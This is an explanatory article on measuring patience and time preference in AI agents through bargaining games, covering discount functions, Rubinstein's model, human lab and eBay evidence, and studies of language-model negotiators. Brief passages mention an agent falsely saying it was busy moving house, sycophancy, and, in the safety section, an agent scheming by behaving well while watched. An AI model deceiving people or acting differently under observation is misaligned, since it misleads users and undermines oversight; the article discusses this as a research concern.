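# Measuring Time Preference and Patience in AI Agents through Bargaining Games

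## What are time preference and patience, and why measure them in an AI agent?

Time preference is how strongly someone prefers a benefit now to the same benefit later. Economists have long measured it in people by offering them choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Researchers now try to measure it in AI agents by offering them the same choices or by watching them bargain. The bargaining method relies on a result from game theory that when two parties take turns making offers and both lose something by waiting, the more patient one should get the larger share. If that holds, the deals an agent makes are some evidence of how patient it is.

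Suppose Ana finds $100 today and $125 in a year equally attractive. A dollar that arrives in a year is then worth 80 cents to her today. Economists call this 0.8 her discount factor, written δ, which is the value to her now of a payoff one period away, as a fraction of its value if it arrived immediately. At δ = 1, she values later payoffs as much as immediate ones, and the closer δ is to zero, the less she values later payoffs. Patience in this sense means only a high discount factor. It differs from persistence, the willingness to keep talking. A negotiator who haggles for forty rounds may be patient, or she may not realize that delay makes the deal worth less to her.

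We can also express the same fact as an interest rate, called the discount rate. Ana's $125 for $100 is a rate of 25 percent a year with annual compounding, or 22.3 percent a year with continuous compounding (−ln 0.8). The continuous version is easier to use when periods differ in length. *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field by Ericson and Laibson (2018), gives this version for continuous time. Both versions need a unit of time, such as a year, to be meaningful.

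The $125 may not measure Ana's time preference. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. If Ana doesn't mind waiting but thinks there is a one in five chance that the payer will vanish within the year, she will also hold out for $125. Money also differs from utility. Ericson and Laibson repeat Frank Ramsey's 1928 point that someone who can borrow and lend at 5 percent should value $105 next year exactly as much as $100 today, however badly she wants to spend it, because she can swap one for the other. It isn't obvious what the corresponding distinction would be for a language model, which spends nothing and, if it discounts at all, discounts a number in a sentence.

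### Three discount functions

Ana's 0.8 applies to a delay of one year. To describe how she values money a week or a decade away, we need a discount function D(t), which gives the value today of a dollar received after a delay t.

The standard discount function is exponential, D(t) = δ^t, so each additional year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937 and, as Frederick and colleagues recount, did not claim that people behave this way. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. An exponential discounter never changes her mind merely because both dates have moved closer. If she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, she must also prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 now, since both choices depend on whether 110δ is more than 100, where δ is the discount factor for one day.

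People sometimes take the $110 in the first choice and the $100 in the second, and experimenters have found similar reversals in pigeons. Richard Thaler found a related pattern in 1981 when he asked subjects how much they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. Solving 15 = X·e^(−rt) for r gives annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent, respectively, so no single exponential rate fits all three answers.

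Hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), has a discount rate that falls with delay. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces a similar effect more crudely, by multiplying the value of all future rewards by a constant β in addition to the ordinary exponential discount factor δ for each period. Ericson and Laibson report that researchers typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. Here is what a delayed $100 is worth today under each function, with parameters chosen so that all three match Ana's valuation at a one-year delay.

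| Discount function | Parameters (time in years) | After a week | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: δ^t | δ = 0.8 | $99.57 | $80.00 | $10.74 |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt) | k = 0.25 | $99.52 | $80.00 | $28.57 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic: 1 now, βδ^t later | β = 5/6, δ = 0.96 | $83.27 | $80.00 | $55.40 |

A researcher who asked only about one-year delays could not tell these three people apart, although their valuations differ widely at ten years. At one week, the exponential and hyperbolic values differ by five cents, so whether hyperbolic discounting is steep at first, as it is usually described, depends heavily on k. A hyperbolic discounter shows the $110 reversal only if k is above 0.1 per day, and at that k, $100 a year away is worth less than $3. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the table shows the reversal without such extreme discounting. She values $110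 tomorrow at about $92, so she takes the $100 today. When both payments are a month away, she applies the same reduction for delay to both, so she waits for the larger one.

An experiment by Daniel Read, described by Frederick and colleagues, suggests a rival explanation for falling rates. Read split a 24-month delay into three 8-month stretches and found about the same rate in each, but more total discounting than when he asked about the 24 months as a whole. On this account, discounting depends on how finely someone divides the delay, not on how far off it lies. Bargaining divides delay into rounds, so the effect could matter there too, though Read's experiment did not involve bargaining.

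### From rounds to years

Bargaining games usually count delay in rounds and not in days. The conversion is

δ = exp(−r × Δ)

where r is the discount rate per year and Δ is the length of a round in years. Ana's r is 0.223. If rounds come a year apart, her per-round discount factor is 0.8. If they come a week apart it is 0.996, and if they come ten seconds apart it is 0.99999993, which for any practical purpose is complete patience.

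Conversely, r = −ln δ / Δ. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used δ = 0.9 as one of the values in their prompts to nine language models negotiating supply contracts. This value implies a discount rate of 10.5 percent a year if rounds are yearly, 126 percent if they are monthly, about 3,800 percent if they are daily, and some 33 million percent if they last ten seconds. Unless the length of a round is specified, δ can't be converted to a yearly rate, and comparing it with one from a study of human savers is a mistake.

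Classical bargaining models treat a round of bargaining as a stretch of real time, which causes little trouble when the negotiators are human. Liang and Xu point out that the two differ for language models, which can exchange a round of messages in seconds, while the contract may then wait days for human review. They therefore separate the discount factor an agent applies between rounds ("strategic patience") from the loss that real delay causes the person or firm it represents ("economic patience"). If a model gives up a noticeable share of a deal to save one ten-second round, ordinary human impatience is too small to explain it. The model may be applying a rule in its prompt or behaving as if the talks could collapse.

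### Four things a measurement might capture

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of human writing and then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any instructions. A persona is a prompt that instructs the model to answer as someone with particular demographic or social characteristics. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An agent is a model that can take many steps, such as making or accepting offers, without a person approving each one. In self-play, two copies of the same model bargain with each other.

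Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes most of these elements. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a market among 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the answers went into the prompt for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals over real belongings without asking the employees for approval. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

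Now suppose such an agent takes $100 today instead of $125 in a year. We can interpret this choice in at least four ways.

An AI agent's patience may reflect a disposition of the model's own. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) argue that training gives language models tendencies that work like preferences, though they deny that the models literally want anything. They argue that an economist can infer these tendencies from a model's choices, as she would infer a person's preferences, if the choices are consistent enough.

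The model may instead be guessing what its user prefers. In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant the exact snowboard he already owned, a poor purchase that nonetheless matched his taste. A discount factor recovered from that agent's choices would be its estimate of his patience, which might be wrong. Cook and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model that picks up signs of hurry in a user might recommend taking the earlier money just because the user seems to want that answer.

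A third possibility is that the model is simply following instructions. One participant asked for an agent that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Claude played the part, but the transcripts are not evidence that Claude has a cowboy's preferences. Similarly, when the prompt contains a discount factor and the model bargains accordingly, the experimenter learns only that it can follow the rule. Liang and Xu describe their discount factor as a parameter they announced themselves, rather than one the human principal supplied or the agent inferred. Cook and colleagues also note that models often put following instructions ahead of maximising their payoff, even when the payoffs are explicit.

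Finally, the model may be imitating human text. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one agent said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving into a new place. An AI agent can't move house, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online. A model could express eagerness for cash in the same way, because people do. It may also imitate academic writing. Cook and colleagues found references to the economics literature in the reasoning that recent models wrote out, and they warn that a model which recognises the question may behave more like an economics student than like a participant. Choices between $100 now and $110 later are among the most recognisable questions of this kind.

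These explanations make different predictions. If the choice reflects a disposition, it should stay the same when the user or the instruction changes, or when the problem is disguised. If the agent is guessing what the user wants, its choice should change with the description of the user. If it is obeying an instruction, its choice should change with the instruction, and if it is reciting a familiar answer, its choice should change when the problem is disguised. Any real choice probably mixes these, and which one matters depends on why the agent is being measured. A firm that delegates its bargaining mainly wants the agent to obey or guess well, and a disposition that still affects the agent's choices is a nuisance. The disposition is what matters for predicting how an agent will act when nobody has said anything about time.

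### Reasons for measuring

The most immediate reason to measure patience in AI agents is that they already bargain for people and firms. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Research on such bargaining has grown too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents, and each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the competition compared prompts rather than models. MIT Sloan reports over 180,000 negotiations in total.

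The competition and Project Deal both give reasons to care about patience, though neither set out to measure it. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, describes a conventional wisdom that a robot "will be endlessly patient", so its counterpart may as well be ruthless. The results counted against this claim, which is about persistence, because agents routinely walked away from an entrant whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics. In Project Deal, where the median price was $12, sellers with the stronger of two Claude models got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. An agent more impatient than its owner could also lose money without the owner noticing.

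Time preference also matters when AI agents give advice. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) observe that people increasingly use language models for decisions that set near-term gains against long-term consequences, though they offer this as background and don't measure it. An adviser that discounted the future as in the table's exponential row would advise a client against locking up $100 for ten years to get $900 back.

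The last reason is safety. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme (pursue hidden aims) over long horizons. A short-sighted agent has reason to take shortcuts that cause harm later. An agent that gives distant outcomes nearly full weight has more reason to forgo an immediate gain for a much later one, for example by behaving well while people are checking. A high discount factor isn't enough to make a system scheme, since the system would also need an aim worth waiting for and the ability to plan that far ahead.

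## How does patience decide who gets what in a bargaining game?

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) showed that patience can determine how two bargainers divide a sum, provided that they take turns making offers and lose something with each refusal. Economists had long tended to think that the sum at stake and what each bargainer wanted were not enough to determine the split, and they attributed the rest to "bargaining ability", as *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts.

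Ana and Ben have $100 to divide. Ana values a dollar next year at 80 cents, so her yearly discount factor is 0.8, while Ben's is 0.9. Ben proposes a split, and Ana accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, a year passes and she makes a proposal, which Ben can accept or reject. They keep alternating like this, with no last round, and if they never agree, both get nothing. Each knows the other's discount factor and cares only about their own money. A year between offers is unrealistically long, but it means Ana's discount factor for each round is 0.8.

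Ben might announce that he will never take less than $90. If Ana believed him, she would do best to take the $10. But Ana could make the same announcement, and if such threats counted, almost any split could be an equilibrium. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player's plan is best from every point of the game onward, including points the players never reach. Ben's threat then counts only if he would want to carry it out when the time came.

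### What a refusal is worth

When Ben makes an offer, Ana compares it with her continuation value, which is today's value of what she expects to get if she rejects the offer and keeps playing. She accepts any offer above that amount and rejects any offer below it. So Ben offers her exactly that amount and keeps the rest.

Let x be the fraction Ben keeps when he proposes, and y the fraction Ana keeps when she proposes. Ben is player 1, with discount factor δ1, and Ana is player 2, with δ2. If Ana refuses, she proposes next year and keeps y, which is worth δ2·y to her now. If Ben refuses one of Ana's offers, he can look forward to δ1·x in the same way. So

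x = 1 − δ2·y

y = 1 − δ1·x

and putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, x is 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. Ben keeps $71.43 and offers Ana $28.57. Ana accepts because if she refused, she could keep $35.71 a year later, which is worth $28.57 to her now. Ben can't gain by offering less, because Ana would refuse and then offer him $64.29, worth only $57.86 to him today. If Ana proposes first, she keeps 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, of the money and Ben gets 0.643.

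This derivation assumed that each player keeps the same fraction every time they propose, so it leaves open whether other equilibria exist in which they don't. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short way to rule them out, which Binmore and his co-authors reproduce. Let m be the least that Ben gets as proposer in any equilibrium, and M the most that Ana gets as proposer. Ana can't expect more than δ2·M from refusing Ben's offer, so m is at least 1 − δ2·M. Ben can expect at least δ1·m from refusing Ana's offer, so M is at most 1 − δ1·m. Together these imply that m is at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2), the share we already found. The same argument with "least" and "most" swapped shows that Ben can't get more than this. Rubinstein's proof is harder because, as Rasmusen (2001) notes, it covers a much wider class of delay costs.

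### What the solution implies

Ben and Ana agree on the first offer, so there is no delay, but the prospect of delay determines the whole split. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) explain in *Patience Is Power* that a more patient player is more willing to hold out for a better deal, and an opponent who recognises this offers the better deal right away.

The size of the surplus doesn't affect the split, so Ben gets 71.4 percent whether it is $100 or $100 million. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) included this game in *GLEE*, a set of economic games for testing language models. They accept that the amount makes no difference for fully rational players, but think it clearly matters to people and to models.

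Ben's share rises with his own discount factor and falls with Ana's. It also depends on who proposes first. If both have the same discount factor δ, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + δ), so the first proposer gets 67 percent at δ = 0.5, 53 percent at 0.9 and 50.3 percent at 0.99. So if two players are equally patient, a large share for the first proposer is a sign that both are impatient. When both are impatient enough, going first can outweigh a small difference in patience. With factors of 0.5 for Ben and 0.45 for Ana, whoever proposes first gets the larger share.

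The first-mover advantage disappears as rounds get shorter, but the advantage of patience doesn't. Ben's 0.9 and Ana's 0.8 correspond to continuous discount rates of 10.5 and 22.3 percent a year. With monthly rounds, Ben gets 68.2 percent if he opens and 67.6 percent if Ana does. As the length of a round goes to zero, both figures approach

r2 / (r1 + r2)

where r1 and r2 are Ben's and Ana's discount rates. That is 67.9 percent here. Even with ten-second rounds, Ben gets more than twice as much as Ana because her discount rate is more than twice his.

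Differences in the eighth decimal place of a discount factor seem unlikely to affect how anyone bargains, and the theory gives a reason for doubt. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. A player who refuses an offer to gain one more cent loses less than a cent by waiting. For $100 the threshold is 0.9999, and an ordinarily impatient person's discount factor over a ten-second round is well above that. Binmore and colleagues judge that this rarely matters in practice, because people's sense of their own discount factor is usually coarser than a cent. A program that exchanges offers in seconds could be an exception.

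Schweighofer-Kodritsch's *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) shows that any hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting still leads to a single equilibrium with immediate agreement. Some departures from present bias (the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards) allow several equilibria, including some with delay and gradually rising offers. In the equilibrium with immediate agreement, a player who refuses an offer waits only one round before the deal, so only the discount on a one-round delay enters the formula. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters who matched Ana's valuation at one year would therefore all strike the same deal with Ben. Running the formula backwards reveals at most that one-round discount.

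### A known last round

Many real negotiations, and most experiments, have a deadline. *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023) starts with the shortest case, the ultimatum game, in which Ben makes one offer and the game ends. Ana's continuation value is zero, so Ben keeps everything. With two rounds, Ana makes the last offer and would keep everything if the game reached that round, so Ben must offer her δ2 in the first round.

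We can continue in this way, working backwards from the last round. If both players have discount factor δ, and x(n) is the first proposer's share with n rounds left, then

x(1) = 1

x(n) = 1 − δ·x(n − 1)

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer's share is 0.1 with two rounds, 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 with three, and 1 − 0.819 = 0.181 with four. The share swings because the last proposer has the stronger position, and adding a round changes who proposes last. Here is the first proposer's share for three pairs of players.

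| Number of rounds | Both 0.9 | Proposer 0.9, responder 0.8 | Both 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, Ben is always the more patient player. He gets 92 percent with three rounds and 34 percent with four. His patience helps him in the four-round game, since he would get only 18 percent against someone as patient as he is, but the extra round lowers his share by far more than his patience raises it.

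High discount factors make this worse. When waiting barely reduces a player's payoff, the player with the last offer can refuse everything until the end, so at δ = 0.99 the first proposer gets 5 percent in a ten-round game. As the number of rounds grows, the shares slowly converge on those in a game with no round limit. Coming within one percentage point takes 38 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 390 at δ = 0.99.

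So the 1/(1 + δ) formula is badly wrong for a short game whose length the players know. The players' knowledge of the limit matters as much as the limit itself. Shapira and colleagues vary whether the players know when the game will end, and they call a horizon "infinite" when it is large and unknown to the agents. A model that guesses a cut-off in such a game is in effect playing the finite game in one row of the table, but the experimenter can't tell which row.

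### Fees and breakdowns

With a discount factor, the loss from each round of delay is a fraction of the prize. Delay can also have a fixed cost, like a lawyer's bill that is the same however much the client stands to win. Rubinstein solved this version too, and the split is much more extreme. If Ben loses $1 for each round without agreement and Ana loses $2, Ben gets the entire $100. If Ben loses $2 and Ana loses $1, Ben gets only $1, even though he still makes the first offer.

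To see why, suppose that Ben expects to keep some amount X when he next proposes. One round earlier, Ana can offer him X − 1 and keep 101 − X. One round before that, Ben can offer Ana $2 less, or 99 − X, and keep X + 1. Going back two rounds gives Ben another dollar each time, and because there is no last round, this continues until he has everything. The fees also break the rule that the size of the surplus doesn't matter. With $1,000 to split, Ben would get all of it, but with the fees reversed he would still get $1. If the two fees are equal, many splits are possible, and some equilibria involve refusals and delay if the fee is at most a third of the sum.

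The number δ can also reflect the risk that talks will break down. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this risk with impatience as a reason to settle. Suppose that Ben and Ana don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a 10 percent chance that an outside event ends the negotiation and leaves both with nothing. A dollar that Ben expects to win next round is then worth 90 cents to him now. The algebra is the same as before, with 1 − p in place of δ, where p is the chance of breakdown. The first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 53 percent, the same share as when both players are impatient with a δ of 0.9.

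When both motives are present, they multiply. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, every refusal carried a 25 percent chance of termination, so even a perfectly patient participant had an effective discount factor of 0.75. A shared breakdown risk also pulls the two players towards an equal split, since it adds the same amount to both discount rates. In the limit of very short rounds, with breakdowns arriving at a rate of λ per year and leaving nothing, Ben's share becomes

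(λ + r2) / (2λ + r1 + r2)

If breakdowns arrive at an average rate of one a year, Ben's share falls from 67.9 percent to 52.5 percent. If two agents exchange offers every ten seconds, with a 1 percent chance of collapse at each refusal, λ is above 31,000 a year. Patience then adds far less than a cent to Ben's share of the $100. Ordinary differences in time preference could hardly show up in such a game, even if they were real.

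### When the players don't know each other

Players in Rubinstein's 1982 game settle immediately, but people often haggle first, possibly because they don't know how much delay hurts the other side. In Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985), player 2 is one of two types, and player 1 doesn't know which.

In the version with fixed fees, Ben loses $2 a round and Ana loses either $6 or $1, but only Ana knows which. If Ben knew her fee was $6, he would get all $100, and if he knew it was $1, he would get $1. Since he doesn't know, the outcome depends on the probability he assigns to a $6 fee before the talks begin.

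| Ben's probability that Ana's fee is $6 | Outcome if it is $6 | Outcome if it is $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Ben gets $100 at once | Ben gets $94, one round later |
| 37.5% to 50% | Ben gets $6 at once | Ben gets nothing, one round later |
| Below 37.5% | Ben gets $1 at once | Ben gets $1 at once |

In the top row, Ben demands everything. If Ana's fee is $1, she refuses, waits a round and asks for $6, keeping $5 after the fee. The delay is rational because it convinces Ben that her fee is $1. If her fee were $6, she would gain nothing by doing the same, because the fee would equal what she won. Ben's beliefs can also matter more than Ana's actual fee. When her fee is $6, he gets $100 if he thinks a $6 fee is 51 percent likely, but $6 if he thinks it is 49 percent likely.

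These results assume that if Ana refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer that would leave her better off only if her fee were low, Ben infers that it is low. Without a restriction like this, the theory allows many outcomes. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) describe a "vast multiplicity" of equilibria in the early papers, even when only one side has a secret.

Some of those equilibria are very wasteful. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues construct one in which both players demand the whole sum for many rounds, because whoever gives way first will face a worse bargain. With the fees above and a probability of 50 percent or less, this can go on for twelve rounds. If Ana's fee is $6, they spend $96 to divide $100, and Ben learns nothing about her during those rounds.

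Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein regarded such equilibria as unreasonable. They required that a player's behaviour stay the same for as long as the other side's beliefs do, which forces agreement by the second round in the fixed-fee game. The survey questioned this assumption because it implies that if everyone expects a player to offer an even split, and the player has demanded 60 percent every time so far, they must still expect an even split next time. The survey also suggested that doubts about whether the opponent is rational may cause at least as much real delay as doubts about the opponent's tastes.

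In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), a player can choose how long to stay silent before answering. When Ben thinks Ana is more likely than not to have the $6 fee, he again demands everything. An Ana with the $1 fee now waits for the length of almost 17 rounds and then offers him nothing, which he accepts. The silence costs her about $17, and it would have cost an Ana with the $6 fee the full $100. Allowing faster replies doesn't shorten the wait, because Ana must still lose enough money to convince Ben that her fee is $1.

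Uncertainty about what the deal is worth to the other side can also prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and each side knows only its own figure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can then complete every worthwhile trade. The best one completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25.

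In Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), where neither side is sure of the other's valuation, bargainers who expect larger gains reach agreement sooner because they lose more by waiting, even if everyone discounts the future at the same rate. At δ = 0.9, a one-round delay costs $5 for a buyer who stands to gain $50 and $1 for a buyer who stands to gain $10. An observer who saw only when each buyer settled could easily mistake the first for the less patient one.

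## Does bargaining reveal patience in people?

Economists have tested the link between patience and bargaining in the laboratory since the 1980s, and the early results were discouraging. In most of the early experiments, the experimenters reduced the sum being divided after each rejection (a "shrinking pie") instead of making anyone wait. If a dollar shrinks to 40 cents after one rejection, a subject who wants only money should bargain as if her discount factor were 0.4, however patient she is otherwise. These games can test whether people respond to a discount factor they are given, but they can't show whether bargaining reveals the one people already have.

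### Shrinking sums

In *Testing Noncooperative Bargaining Theory* (1985), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave pairs of players two rounds to divide 100 pence, which fell to 25 pence if the second player refused the opening offer. The equilibrium opening offer is about 25 pence, but the most common offer was 50. When people who had played second then went first, however, their offers clustered near 25 pence. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton thought that people play more strategically and less fairly as they come to understand the game, though the instructions had also urged subjects to maximise their winnings.

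In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, Ochs and Roth (1989) varied the number of rounds and the players' discount factors, and found that the equilibrium had little predictive power. In one of their games, with two rounds and a responder whose discount factor is 0.4, the equilibrium opening offer is 40 percent. Raising the responder's discount factor to 0.6 raises the equilibrium offer to 60 percent, while adding a third round to the first game lowers it to 16 percent. In a later replication of these three games with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, the average offers were 42, 45 and 43 percent, respectively.

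The rejections were just as hard to explain. Suppose a responder with a discount factor of 0.4 turns down $40 out of $100. The entire $100 in the next round would be worth only $40 to her, so any counteroffer that gives the other player something leaves her worse off. Ochs and Roth found such rejections in their own data and in data from earlier experiments, and concluded that the players cared about something besides money.

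In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues tested whether subjects looked at the later rounds of a bargaining game. Players divided $5, which fell to $2.50 and then $1.25 if offers were refused. Each amount stayed hidden in a box on the screen until the player moved the cursor over it. The equilibrium offer is $1.25, but subjects offered a little over $2 on average. They looked mostly at the first amount, and in some games they never opened the later boxes. Players who didn't look at how much would be lost after a refusal couldn't have been responding to that loss. Offers fell when the opponent was a computer, which removed most reasons to be fair, and came close to equilibrium only after the experimenters taught subjects to work backwards from the last round.

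Experiments without a known last round, which are closer to Rubinstein's model, were little better at revealing patience. *Bargaining and Time Preferences* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2020), an earlier version of *Patience Is Power*, reviews three of them. Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990) compared equal with unequal discount factors and found no significant advantage for the player who lost less by waiting. Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992) kept the sum fixed and varied the chance that a refusal would end the game. In theory, the first proposer should demand 53 percent of the sum when that chance is 10 percent and 86 percent when it is five in six, but average demands were the same in both cases.

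The third experiment was more favourable to the theory, but its subjects had first gone through a long paid training phase against a robot. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. By assuming that players adjust to recent experience, they could predict quite well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous game's agreement. Such players may eventually reach the equilibrium, but until then their offers depend on the last game as well as on the discount factors.

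### Delaying the money but not the talk

An alternative is to make people wait for real money. Manzini did this in a 2001 experiment that Kim and colleagues describe. She first measured her subjects' discount factors and then had them play a two-round game, in which an immediate agreement paid out the next day and a later one paid out after a month. The proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors before making an offer, but their offers were essentially uncorrelated with those factors.

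Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. Patient people may also be more cautious, better at arithmetic or less concerned with fairness, and any of these could affect what they offer. The usual methods for measuring discount factors are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning the cost of waiting at random.

In one experiment, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained in pairs over $50. Each session lasted about an hour and a half, and offers followed each other quickly. But each rejection delayed a player's payment by either a week or a month, depending on the group the experimenters had assigned them to. If a weekly player and a monthly player agreed in the third round, the first was paid after two weeks and the second after two months. Both players knew both delays. Everyone played ten games with changing partners,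 and was paid for one game drawn at random.

This design separates two delays that Rubinstein's model treats as one, the time it takes to exchange offers and the time it takes to get paid. If rounds were a month apart, impatient subjects might drop out, and those who stayed might become more or less willing to wait. In a single session, the same person with the same preferences makes every decision. The experimenters gave some people a shorter wait, which has the same effect in the model as making them more patient. They chose these people at random, so any systematic difference between the groups' offers must come from the delays.

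Three pairings tested different predictions. The table gives the average share that each type of player demanded when making the first offer.

| Pairing | All ten games | Last five games |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly player / monthly player | 54.1% / 52.1% | 54.7% / 51.5% |
| The same, with every payment a further week away | 53.2% / 53.2% | 53.5% / 52.9% |
| Weekly player with a further week's wait / ordinary weekly player | 53.3% / 51.9% | 52.7% / 51.9% |

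In the first pairing, weekly players demanded more than monthly players, as every common theory of discounting predicts. The difference was statistically strong but amounted to 2 percent of the money, because about half of all opening proposals were equal splits. The difference grew with experience, from less than 1 percentage point in the first five games to just over 3 in the last five.

The second pairing added a week to every payment, including those after an immediate agreement. The weekly player should still have the advantage, but average demands were identical. The 2020 version of the paper described this pairing as strong confirmation of the theory. The 2024 version reports no significant difference, except among proposals for more than half, and suggests that the advantage of patience may depend on whether someone can be paid today.

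The third pairing tested present bias. Both players lost a week with each rejection, but one of them also had to wait an extra week for payment whatever happened. The extra week makes no difference to an exponential discounter, because it applies whether she accepts or refuses. A present-biased player who can be paid today is tempted to accept a poor offer, but one who has to wait another week anyway is not. An opponent who knows this can demand more from the player who can be paid today. Players with the extra week demanded more, and Kim and colleagues conclude that people recognise and exploit present bias in others.

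Fairness might also explain the difference, since a player whose money comes a week late might feel entitled to a larger share as compensation. The authors reply that ordinary weekly players should then often have offered more than half, but they did so in only 9 percent of their proposals in the first five games and 4 percent in the last five. Compensation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, and it had shrunk to 0.8 by the last five games, so the case for present bias is weaker than the case for the basic advantage of patience.

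After the bargaining, the experimenters measured some subjects' discounting with a standard choice task. People who discounted less tended to demand more, but the correlations were very weak and almost never significant. This may be because subjects knew the delay the experimenter had announced but could not see how patient their opponent was. The experiment shows that publicly known differences in waiting costs affect demands, but it gives little reason to think an observer could infer a particular student's patience from her demands.

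### Haggling on eBay

Students dividing a windfall may be unusually ready to split it evenly. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Matthew Backus and colleagues, 2020) instead studied ordinary buyers and sellers, using over 25 million listings from eBay's Best Offer platform. On Best Offer, a buyer can propose a price and the two sides can exchange counteroffers. About a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Most ended in delay or no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the eBay data, more patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

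The eBay evidence agrees with the theory, but patience was not randomly assigned to buyers. The data don't include buyers' discount factors either, so researchers have to infer patience from behaviour. A buyer who seems patient may instead want the item less or have found another seller, and either would help her get a lower price. Kim and colleagues call the field evidence suggestive and at best weakly favourable.

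Private information may also change how people bargain. In *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, a seller named a price in each period, the buyer could accept it or wait, and delay reduced both sides' payoffs. Subjects followed simple rules of thumb instead of the equilibrium strategy. If eBay's traders do the same, a slow concession may reflect only habit, not patience.

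### People bargaining with an AI

If people offer half out of fairness, they might offer less to a machine. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. They used the three-round game from Ochs and Roth with discount factors of 0.6 for the first proposer and 0.4 for the responder, so the equilibrium offer was 16 points out of 100. Participants in the first group bargained with each other. Those in the second bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that received the rules but no advice on strategy. Its points went to nobody. The third group also faced GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50 percent chance of receiving what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, so the AI's points could become another person's money.

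| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose points could pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI less, but still more than twice the equilibrium amount. Only one participant ever offered exactly 16, and only one offered less. Offers fell by nearly a point per game, which suggests that proposers were learning how strong their position was, but ten games were far too few for them to reach equilibrium.

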